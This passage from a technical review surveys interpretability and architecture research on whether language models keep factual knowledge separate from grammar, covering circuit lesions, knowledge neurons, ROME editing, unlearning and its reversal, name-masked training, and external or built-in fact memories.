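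A result from Kisako and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One of their grammar tasks asked for the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence, such as "students" in "many students study". The circuits for verb agreement, pronoun gender and word meaning never scored above 0.11 on this task, while the circuit for writing sums in words scored between 0.22 and 0.82. In both the head-word task and the sums task, the model has to follow an instruction and reproduce something from the prompt. That similarity apparently mattered more than whether the task was about language.

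The operations don't explain all of the clustering either. The task with later years has no answer to copy, but it clustered with the copying tasks. Completing "Roses are a type of" requires a stored association, like naming a capital, but it clustered with grammar. A better test would vary task type and operation independently, putting the answer in the prompt for some grammar tasks and some factual tasks. A factual prompt could, for instance, state the capital a sentence earlier.

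### How specific a circuit is

Hanna and colleagues tested what a circuit can do when the rest of the model receives the wrong input. They did not report whether a model can still get agreement right after losing its capitals circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran that kind of test on five models. They removed the circuit for each of six other tasks and measured the damage to all six. The tasks included addition and school science questions but no grammar.

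When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was small because circuits for different tasks shared many components. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits and 14 of them were feed-forward layers, which fits the backbone that Hanna and colleagues described. Deleting the whole components of a capitals circuit would probably damage many of the model's other abilities.

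Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. They also varied much more from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. If the same is true of capitals, the neurons that matter for France may mostly differ from those that matter for Italy, and an average over many countries would describe neither set well.

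Li and Subramani also compared two methods of finding circuits. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that the method used by Hanna and colleagues found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An overlap of 0.11 or 0.15 therefore means little by itself. It is more useful to compare circuits found by the same method, though the results may change with another method. Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues each used only one method.

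Other work from 2026 has found smaller circuits and studied larger models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, including in sentences from Wikipedia. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the circuit kept changing and shrinking long afterwards. The result of comparing circuits may therefore depend on when in training researchers compare them.

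For facts, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the neurons that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Some neurons responded to capitals in general, and others made the model more likely to answer with the name of a capital. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reported circuits for factual questions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, almost nine times the size of the largest model Hanna and colleagues studied.

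Researchers could combine these approaches by finding the neurons for agreement and for several kinds of fact in one model, then removing each set and testing everything else. If removing the agreement neurons harmed grammar but not factual recall, and removing the fact neurons did the reverse, that would be much stronger evidence for separate circuits than a difference between 0.01 and 0.11.

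## Finding and removing single facts and single grammar rules

The circuit for naming capitals includes many connections that serve every country, so it doesn't show where a model stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find and then delete or rewrite single facts, and later single grammar rules. Most have searched the feed-forward layers.

### Feed-forward layers as memory

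Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in such a layer works as a small memory with a key and a value. Leaving out a constant, the layer's output is

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of neuron $i$, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. A neuron whose key matches the text adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to the match. In principle, one neuron could have a key that matches "France" and a value that makes "Paris" more likely.

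In the experiments, the layers seemed to store patterns, but few of them were facts, and the layers blended them. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons and found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text ending in "substitutes" or text about television shows. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word was not the top prediction of any single neuron.

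Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts directly. They used BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

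"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept only neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact, to exclude those that responded to just one phrasing. This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The paper had adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is not itself a finding.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. If "Dublin" had a probability of 0.90, it would fall to 0.64 and remain the model's first choice. Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by disabling 20 neurons for each. Perplexity on birthplaces doubled, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1%. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. The damage was selective compared with other facts, but they did not report whether the model's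 grammar had suffered.

### Tracing and rewriting a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the internal states that carry a fact. Causal tracing on "France, whose capital," would have three steps.

1. Run the model normally and save its internal states.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of "France", so that "Paris" becomes less likely.
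3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved state restored, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts as it processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

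They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a table that turns a key into a value. To make Lyon the capital of France, they would take the layer's activations at "France" as the key $k_*$ and search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Lyon". They would then replace $W$ with a matrix $W'$ that maps $k_*$ to $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by

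$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*},$$

where $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 for "France" itself. If it were 0.1 for "Belgium", Belgium would get a tenth of the change.

The table compares ROME with other methods on GPT-2 XL. The fluency score falls when a model's text becomes repetitive.

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right | Fluency score |
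|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% | 627 |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% | 622 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 88% | 40% | 607 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99% | 49% | 70% | 621 |
| Knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% | 570 |

ROME changed the facts and hardly changed the fluency score. However, the score only measures repetition, so a model that wrote "the keys is" without repeating itself would also keep its score. Fifteen volunteers who compared samples of text found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from constrained fine-tuning, although their scores in the table are almost the same. Meng and colleagues accept that the score doesn't capture some of the loss of fluency.

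### From "France" to "Paris"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the order in which GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J use the parts of a prompt to recall a fact. They stopped the last position from attending to earlier words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "whose capital" in "France, whose capital", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject, such as "France", lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers.

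1. At "France", early feed-forward layers add many associated words to the residual stream, perhaps "French", "Europe" and "Paris".
2. Attention brings information from "whose capital" to the final comma.
3. In the upper layers, an attention head at the comma uses that information to pick out "Paris" from the material at "France" and copy it across.

Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The attention heads that did it often stored links between subjects and answers in their own weights, so even these models did not store facts only in feed-forward layers. The division also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual recall in Qwen models depends more on attention than on feed-forward layers.

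The first step adds associations as well as facts. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens at the end of a subject's name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". To answer a question about Sukarno's country, the model has to select the right item from this mixture, so it is hard to say that any one step contains the fact.

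### Edits that work in the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing, which is meant to find where a model stores a fact, barely predicted where edits to GPT-J would succeed. The study used 652 facts that the model could recall. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

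These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. The high success rate is stronger evidence against the idea that a fact has a specific location, because it means researchers can write a false fact into layers where tracing found little sign of the true one. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them.

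A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together raise the score of "Paris" by 5 points. An edit in layer 6 that raises "Lyon" by 9 points will change the answer while leaving layers 16 to 20 unedited. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but not that it normally does, which a lesion tests.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, ran such a lesion on GPT-2 Small. They found the feed-forward layer where the fact that Kobe Bryant played basketball was easiest to edit and set its entire output to zero, but the model still predicted "basketball". They call this conclusive evidence that the fact is not in that layer. The evidence is strong, but self-repair of the kind McGrath and colleagues found could also have preserved the answer.

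### Grammar neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, raised a different objection. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun, and found one neuron in BERT for singular words and another for plural words. Disabling the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. But it made "scattered" less likely too, although that word only tends to precede plural nouns and can go with a singular one (as in "scattered rioting"). The neuron seems to respond to which words occur together as well as to the grammar rule.

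These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and disabling them had just as little effect, changing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. ROME could also edit agreement, but only superficially. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", the model still used a plural verb for "The pilots near the taxi drivers". Edits to facts had similar limits. A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

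Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge, and that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism. They are right that finding and editing a neuron does not show that it stores knowledge, since the same procedure works for plural words such as "these" and "those". The evidence for a shared mechanism is much weaker. The method found particular neurons for plural words, and the neurons for grammar and facts could be distinct even if they were in the same layers. Checking this would require disabling the plural neuron and testing the model on capital cities, and the researchers report no such test.

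### A single axis for agreement

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions in the residual stream instead of neurons. The method finds directions along which activations vary from prompt to prompt and which also affect the model's preference for plural over singular verbs. In six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, a single direction $q$ in a late layer was enough. Removing it from an activation $h$ gives

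$$\tilde{h} = h - (q^\top h)\,q.$$

The test prompts resembled "The key near the cabinets", where the subject and a second noun differ in number. The score is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a prompt with a singular subject does, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | Intact | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
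| GPT-2 Small | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

A model that had lost all information about number should score 0.5, not 0.241. The design of the prompts probably explains the lower scores. If the damaged model could no longer use the number of "key" but still had a weak tendency to agree with "cabinets", it would usually choose the wrong verb. The lesion would then have removed information about the subject's number but left other information about number in place.

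The axis is also only part of the rule. In GPT-2 Small, earlier layers identify the subject, and the axis, in layer 11 of 12, carries the result to the verb. Reversing the axis for "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Schiffman did not test factual recall, but one text sample is consistent with a separation of grammar from stored content. Prompted with the opening of a famous passage from the US Declaration of Independence, GPT-2 Medium with its axis reversed wrote "that all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator", making agreement errors while reciting the text from memory. This is only an anecdote, since the procedure intervened only where the model was likely to produce a form of "to be", and reciting a passage differs from answering a question.

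### The missing half of each experiment

Christensen and Smith provide a possible counterpart, also in GPT-2 Small. They split the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, and trained the split so that as few pieces as possible were active on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Two pieces of the first feed-forward layer were active only for Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Suppressing these pieces made the model much less likely to predict the right sport, but had little effect on 100 other simple statements, such as "The sun is a star".

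The damage affected the fact in only one direction. The model became less reliable at recalling golf from Tiger Woods, but it still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". Christensen and Smith did not test grammar with minimal pairs, and Schiffman did not test facts, so neither study establishes even a single dissociation between the two abilities.

One could easily make both lesions in copies of GPT-2 Small and give each copy both tests. Removing the agreement axis would probably leave knowledge of golf intact, and suppressing the golf piece would probably leave agreement intact. This would prove very little, because any two items that use slightly different weights can produce the same pattern if the lesions are small enough. Christensen and Smith's experiment already comes close to a double dissociation between golf and basketball, but that doesn't mean the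 model has a module for each sport.

A more informative experiment would need lesions that generalise. In one copy of a model that knows many facts, such as Llama 3.1, a lesion found using some kinds of fact would have to remove other kinds too. In another copy, a lesion found using subject-verb agreement would have to damage other grammar rules, such as the use of "these" and "those" with plural nouns. Researchers would then test both copies on both facts and grammar, with the usual controls for difficulty, comprehension and random damage.

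The search for a single lesion that removes factual recall in general may fail. Dai and colleagues found that two facts about different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average, so recall of capitals and recall of sports may share only machinery that grammar also uses. Failure would mean that the model stores many facts separately, with no single store that an experimenter could remove. It would not mean that the model handles facts and grammar in the same way.

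### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a model after training, usually because the knowledge is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Most methods retrain the model instead of searching for neurons. They make the right answers less likely, or disrupt the model's internal states on the unwanted topic, while continuing to train it on ordinary text so that it keeps its other abilities.

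Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model with little loss of fluency. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used it on a 7-billion-parameter model to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about that subject fell from 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only one point, and its rating as a conversation partner fell from 7.3 to 7.1 out of 10. Judged by its answers alone, the model seems to have lost the targeted knowledge and stayed fluent.

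A little retraining can bring the knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set, so that the models could not simply be learning the answers afresh. If a model had unlearned all capitals, for example, they could retrain it on the capitals of Italy and Spain and then ask for the capital of France. For facts from the models' original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining text did not contain the answers, most of these facts must still have been in the weights, and the models had what clinicians would call a loss of access rather than a loss of storage.

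Researchers have also found that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts to be removed in a short extra round of training. Many tests teach a model invented facts this way and then remove them, so these tests may overstate how robust unlearning is.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can behave as if it had never learned an ability and still have that ability hidden in its weights. They trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, but a few steps of retraining restored the unwanted ability. Training a new model from random weights on the unlearned model's outputs protected better against this, because the new model copied the behaviour without the hidden ability. This method takes nearly as much compute as training a model again. Starting from a partly randomised copy reduces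 the compute but gives up some of the protection.

A model may also store the same content more than once. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on English text written in several artificial vocabularies that had no tokens in common. The models largely learned English separately for each vocabulary, although they could in principle have learned it once and reused it. With eight vocabularies, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach the same performance. They also found that when small models learned about the same people from both biographies and question-answer pairs, the two formats competed for capacity instead of reinforcing each other.

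Howe and Wingate did not study unlearning, and most of their models were very small. But if larger models also keep partly separate copies of a fact, unlearning it in question form could leave it intact in encyclopedia form. A thorough test of removal would therefore check for the fact in both directions and in several formats, then check again after retraining the model on related facts.

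## Training models that keep facts outside the language component

Removing facts from a finished model is hard because training mixes them into the same weights as everything else. Several groups have therefore changed the training so that facts either never reach the weights or are stored in a part that engineers can switch off. This is the architectural modularity that Mahowald and colleagues proposed. Lesioning such a model involves less guesswork because its designers know in advance where the facts should be. They still have to test whether the facts went there and whether copies remain elsewhere.

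### Masking the names

The simplest way to keep facts out of a model is to keep them out of its training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a program that recognises names to replace each one with its type and a number. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes something like "GPE12 is the capital of GPE7", where GPE stands for a country, city or state. A name keeps its label throughout a document, but the program reassigns labels for each new document. The model can therefore learn that countries have capitals, and how to keep track of names within a text, but not which city is the capital of which country. Dates, numbers and pronouns stay in the text. When someone uses the model, the program masks the names in the question and any accompanying documents, then restores the real names in the answer.

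The group trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text was masked. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the group also varied the share of names it masked.

| Names masked | Closed-book recall | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 55.6% |
| Half | 20.9% | 55.9% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% | 58.4% |
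| All that the program found | 2.9% | 60.8% |

Recall fell to near chance as more names were masked, even though the program missed 10–13% of names, while common-sense scores rose by about five points.

Two further results suggest that the low recall score is not a result of masking the test questions, which would make them unanswerable because no model could name the capital of GPE7. The score was the same 2.9% when the group left the real names in the questions. An ordinary model that the group trained further on masked text still scored 28.5%, which it could hardly have done if the names in the questions had been masked. The second result also shows that masking has to start at the beginning of training, since adding it later leaves most of the facts in place.

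There is less evidence that the models stayed fluent. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 65.8% with masking and 64.4% without. The only clear loss was on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where the model scored 61.2% without masking and 58.8% with it. Guessing gives 50% on that test. Cohen and colleagues report no minimal-pair tests or ratings of generated text.

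After 10 billion tokens, the training loss was 0.82 for the ordinary model and 2.14 for the knowledgeless one, or perplexities of about 2.3 and 8.5. A researcher who judged language ability by perplexity would wrongly conclude that masking had badly damaged it. Much of the gap probably comes from the names and labels themselves, since nothing in "PERSON74 was born in" indicates which place comes next.

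### Answering from documents

A model that doesn't store facts is useful only if it can understand text that supplies them. Cohen and colleagues tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens, giving them Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. The tests were Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which ask for short answers, often names, and FEVER, which asks whether the evidence supports a claim.

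| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model | Declined to answer (ordinary) | Declined to answer (knowledgeless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The group reports relative improvements of 20–25%. That is about right for the first two tests, but the gain on FEVER is only 6%.

How good these results are depends on whether the scores count declined questions as wrong or leave them out. If they count as wrong, the knowledgeless model did better on all three tests despite declining more often. If they are left out, it correctly answered roughly 36% of all questions on Natural Questions (against 32% for the ordinary model) and 53% on TriviaQA (against 48%), but 67% on FEVER (against 69%). Its higher FEVER score could then just reflect that it declined more questions.

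Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also improved. On questions with supporting text, the average gap between the two fell from 11.5 to 8.3 percentage points. The knowledgeless model had its biggest advantage when the search missed the right passage, scoring 62.7 against the ordinary model's 54.3. When the search found the passage, the scores were 89.4 and 86.1. Cohen and colleagues think that the ordinary model relies on partly memorized associations when the evidence is poor, and that the knowledgeless model has fewer of them.

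That is plausible, but the masking program may also be helping during the test, because it labels every name as a person, place or organisation. If the question is who wrote a novel and the passage contains PERSON3, GPE8 and ORGANIZATION2, the labels alone are nearly enough to identify the answer. The ordinary model doesn't get these labels. This would fit the smaller gain on FEVER, where the answer is a verdict and not a name. The group compared masking with other ways of corrupting the training text, such as swapping names at random, which brought only small gains (38.1 on Natural Questions at best). But those models had no type labels either, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of masking from that of the labels. When the group left the real names in a version of FEVER that came with its evidence, the knowledgeless model's score dropped from 93.8 to 89.6. The same check on Natural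 Questions and TriviaQA would show how much of the larger gains comes from the labels.

The researchers also fine-tuned every model on each benchmark before testing it, so the scores don't show how a general-purpose assistant would behave. And an ordinary model trained on 10 billion tokens stores few facts. Current models train on trillions, so they store many more facts that could interfere with reading comprehension, but they would also lose much more knowledge if those facts were kept out.

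### Looking facts up in a database

A designer can move facts into a database instead of deleting them, and teach the model to look them up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built such models, now called limited memory models, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of Wikipedia. Each fact has the form (entity, relation) → value, for example (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
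2. The researchers inserted a lookup into the text at each fact, consisting of a query and the value that the database returns.
3. They trained the model on this text but left the returned values out of the loss.
4. In use, the model writes a query when it needs a fact, a program inserts the closest match from the database, and the model carries on writing.

The third step is what discourages memorising. The training loss is

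$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 if token $x_t$ belongs to a returned value and 1 otherwise. Training rewards the model for asking where Napoleon was born, and for continuing sensibly once it has the answer, but not for predicting "Ajaccio" itself.

The 382-million-parameter model wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It did about as well as the ordinary model on five tests of language understanding. Facts can also be deleted without retraining. On a benchmark of 200 fictional authors, removing the relevant rows made the model forget the authors but keep its other knowledge.

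Zhao and colleagues then disabled the database, which is the lesion that matters most for judging the separation.

| Model | Completing factual statements | Correct statements in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 14.0% |
| Limited memory | 58.1% | 31.9% |
| Limited memory, database disabled | 38.5% | 12.8% |

Without its database, the model could still complete about three quarters as many statements as the ordinary model. Some of these completions may be guesses. One item begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a model can guess "actor" without having seen his name in training, especially since the test accepts the right word anywhere in the first five guesses. But the researchers say that some knowledge remains in the weights. The two models differ even less on the biographies, perhaps because a model this small has little knowledge of individual people to lose.

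*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) adds database lookups to a model that has already finished its ordinary training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models to query YAGO, a public database of about 109 million facts. The 8-billion-parameter version correctly answered 80.6% of a set of questions about obscure subjects. When every query came back empty, it scored 27.2%, almost the same as the original model before fine-tuning (27.3%). Losing the lookups removed only what the database had added, because everything Qwen3 knew was still in its weights. The researchers intended this, and made one lookup in ten fail during training so that the model would learn to fall back on its own memory.

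The database can still override that memory. Crespin and colleagues replaced all the facts about 400 entities in the database with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get the population and location of London. A 4-billion-parameter model gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time. When they put the same altered facts into the prompt of an ordinary model, it did so 87.3% of the time, and 77.8% for the most famous entities, where its own memory was presumably strongest. Changing a model's answer from outside therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped storing the original fact.

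### Switching off one source at a time

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, kept the facts inside the network but tried to control where they were stored. They divided each feed-forward layer into a backbone of 500 neurons, which is active for all text, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each of Wikipedia's 6 million articles switches on its own combination of 100 sinks, which a random number generator picks using the article's title.

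Facts collect in the sinks without anyone assigning them there, because other articles interfere less with the sinks than with the backbone. When the model trains on a fact that appears in only one article, both the backbone and that article's sinks start to learn it. Every other article then changes the backbone, but only about one in 80 uses any given sink, so the sinks learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact correctly, training no longer pushes the backbone to learn it, and the backbone gradually loses what it had learned. A fact that many articles mention keeps reappearing with different sinks, so the backbone learns it.

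To remove an article, the researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar article instead of its own. They counted a fact as retained if the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than it assigned plausible wrong answers on average. The 1-billion-parameter model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the article showed the same pattern.

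In a second experiment, one group of sinks was assigned to the seven Harry Potter books. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with these sinks on, and about a city council in a place called "Durham, Mass." with them off. The prose was of similar quality in both cases, grammatical but rambling, as is typical of a model this small. With the sinks off, further training on part of the books did not help the model recover the rest any faster than a model that had never been trained on them, whereas the same training reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

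The model scored about the same as a standard model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%. These tests could not have shown much damage, though, since both models were close to guessing on one of them.

The isolation works well, but it separates what is peculiar to one source from what many sources share, rather than knowledge from language. Many articles imply that Paris is the capital of France, so the model should learn that fact in the backbone, along with the grammar. If one author had a peculiar turn of phrase, it should end up in that author's sinks. Because grammar is shared across sources and most obscure facts are not, switching off a sink can look like a loss of knowledge with fluency intact.

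### Lookup tables inside the model

The largest models with a built-in memory use Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added large tables of vectors to a transformer at two of its layers. At each position, the model takes the last two and the last three tokens, such as "the Great" and "Alexander the Great", and a fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers. The rows at those numbers supply two vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The layer then adds roughly

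$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v$$

to the residual stream, where $h$ is the current content of the stream and $d$ is its length (the formula first rescales $h$ and $k$ to a standard size). The first factor is a gate between 0 and 1. It suppresses the value if the retrieved rows do not suit the context, for instance because two unrelated phrases happen to share a row.

A lookup covers only a few tokens, so it can't complete "France, whose capital," by itself. At the second comma, the last three tokens no longer include "France". The table can add associations at "France", but attention still has to carry "Paris" forward to the second comma.

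With the tables switched off, a model with 27 billion parameters kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on tests of reading comprehension. The reading tests supply the relevant text, so a model that has lost facts but can still read should pass them. Some of them are multiple-choice, but guessing can't explain the result. On a four-choice test with a normal score of 80%, pure guessing would keep about 30% of the score, far below 81%. Cheng and colleagues caution that the model never trained without its tables, so some of the drop may come from the disruption of removing them rather than from the loss of the facts they held.

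They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of facts, but removing the tables may instead stop the model from recognising names, and so from reaching facts stored elsewhere. In clinical terms, this would be a failure of access rather than storage. An ordinary transformer needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person. The tables do much of this in a single step, and the rest of the model has learned to rely on them. The benchmark results fit this explanation fairly well. Compared with a model of equal size without tables, this one gained 5.0 points on a set of reasoning problems, but only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, a test of obscure facts. If the tables were mainly a store of facts, the gains should have been larger on the two factual tests than on the reasoning problems.

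The gate also opens for stock phrases such as "By the way", so the tables hold pieces of language as well as names.

A released model now uses Engram. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tables with 196 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar memory. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of both models' tables to zero.

| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, zeroed |
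|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

They write that DeepSeek's "answers stay well formed, but the facts are wrong". This is the clearest description of fluency without knowledge in any of these studies, but it refers to short answers, and the paper doesn't support it with any measure of grammar or fluency.

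The lesion mostly affected obscure facts. DeepSeek's model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, whereas the earlier 27-billion-parameter model kept 29%. DeepSeek's released model is much larger, and its main network has evidently learned many common facts. How much a model relies on its memory for facts therefore depends on the capacity of the rest of the model.

A milder lesion caused losses in an order also seen in semantic dementia. When Chen and colleagues stored the tables at about one bit per number, DeepSeek's model lost 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least-viewed subjects and 1.5 on the quarter with the most-viewed. Qwen's model lost the most on the second-least-viewed quarter. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the DeepSeek model with compressed tables answered with another novelist, Ellen Gilchrist, instead of Anthony Burgess, so it had kept the author's category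 despite losing his identity.

### Facts without fluency

All these lesions and training methods remove facts while leaving language more or less intact. None of the studies damages language while sparing facts, so each result is at best a single dissociation.

The knowledgeless models come closest to ruling out a shared resource, since masking lowered factual recall and raised common sense. But the two abilities could still be competing for the same weights. A model that uses fewer weights for names has more left for everything else, so masking could have these opposite effects even if facts and common sense are thoroughly mixed together in an ordinary model.

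The missing case is a system that has lost its language but can still use its facts, which a limited memory model could provide in principle. If someone deleted the language model and kept the database, a direct query for (France, capital) would still return "Paris", just as looking it up in a printed encyclopedia would. Together with the result of disabling the database, this would make a double dissociation, though one that the designers had guaranteed in advance.

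Whether deleting the language model counts as losing language while keeping knowledge depends on how we test the database that remains. If the questions have to be in English, the deletion destroys factual recall too. Querying the database directly avoids this problem, as pictures did for the two men with global aphasia. But the men could apply what they knew to unfamiliar drawings, whereas a database returns a stored value and cannot judge whether a criminal is likely to arrest a cop. The database therefore seems to preserve a separate store of facts, but not the ability to use them.

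The separation would be more convincing if the memory also worked with a different language component. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) reports that a model with 0.7 billion parameters could use memory tables trained in a 7-billion-parameter model. The tables' contents, whether facts or something else, can therefore be reused without the original model. However, the smaller model still had to be trained with the tables in place, so they can't simply be added to any model without further training.

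### What the language component has to keep

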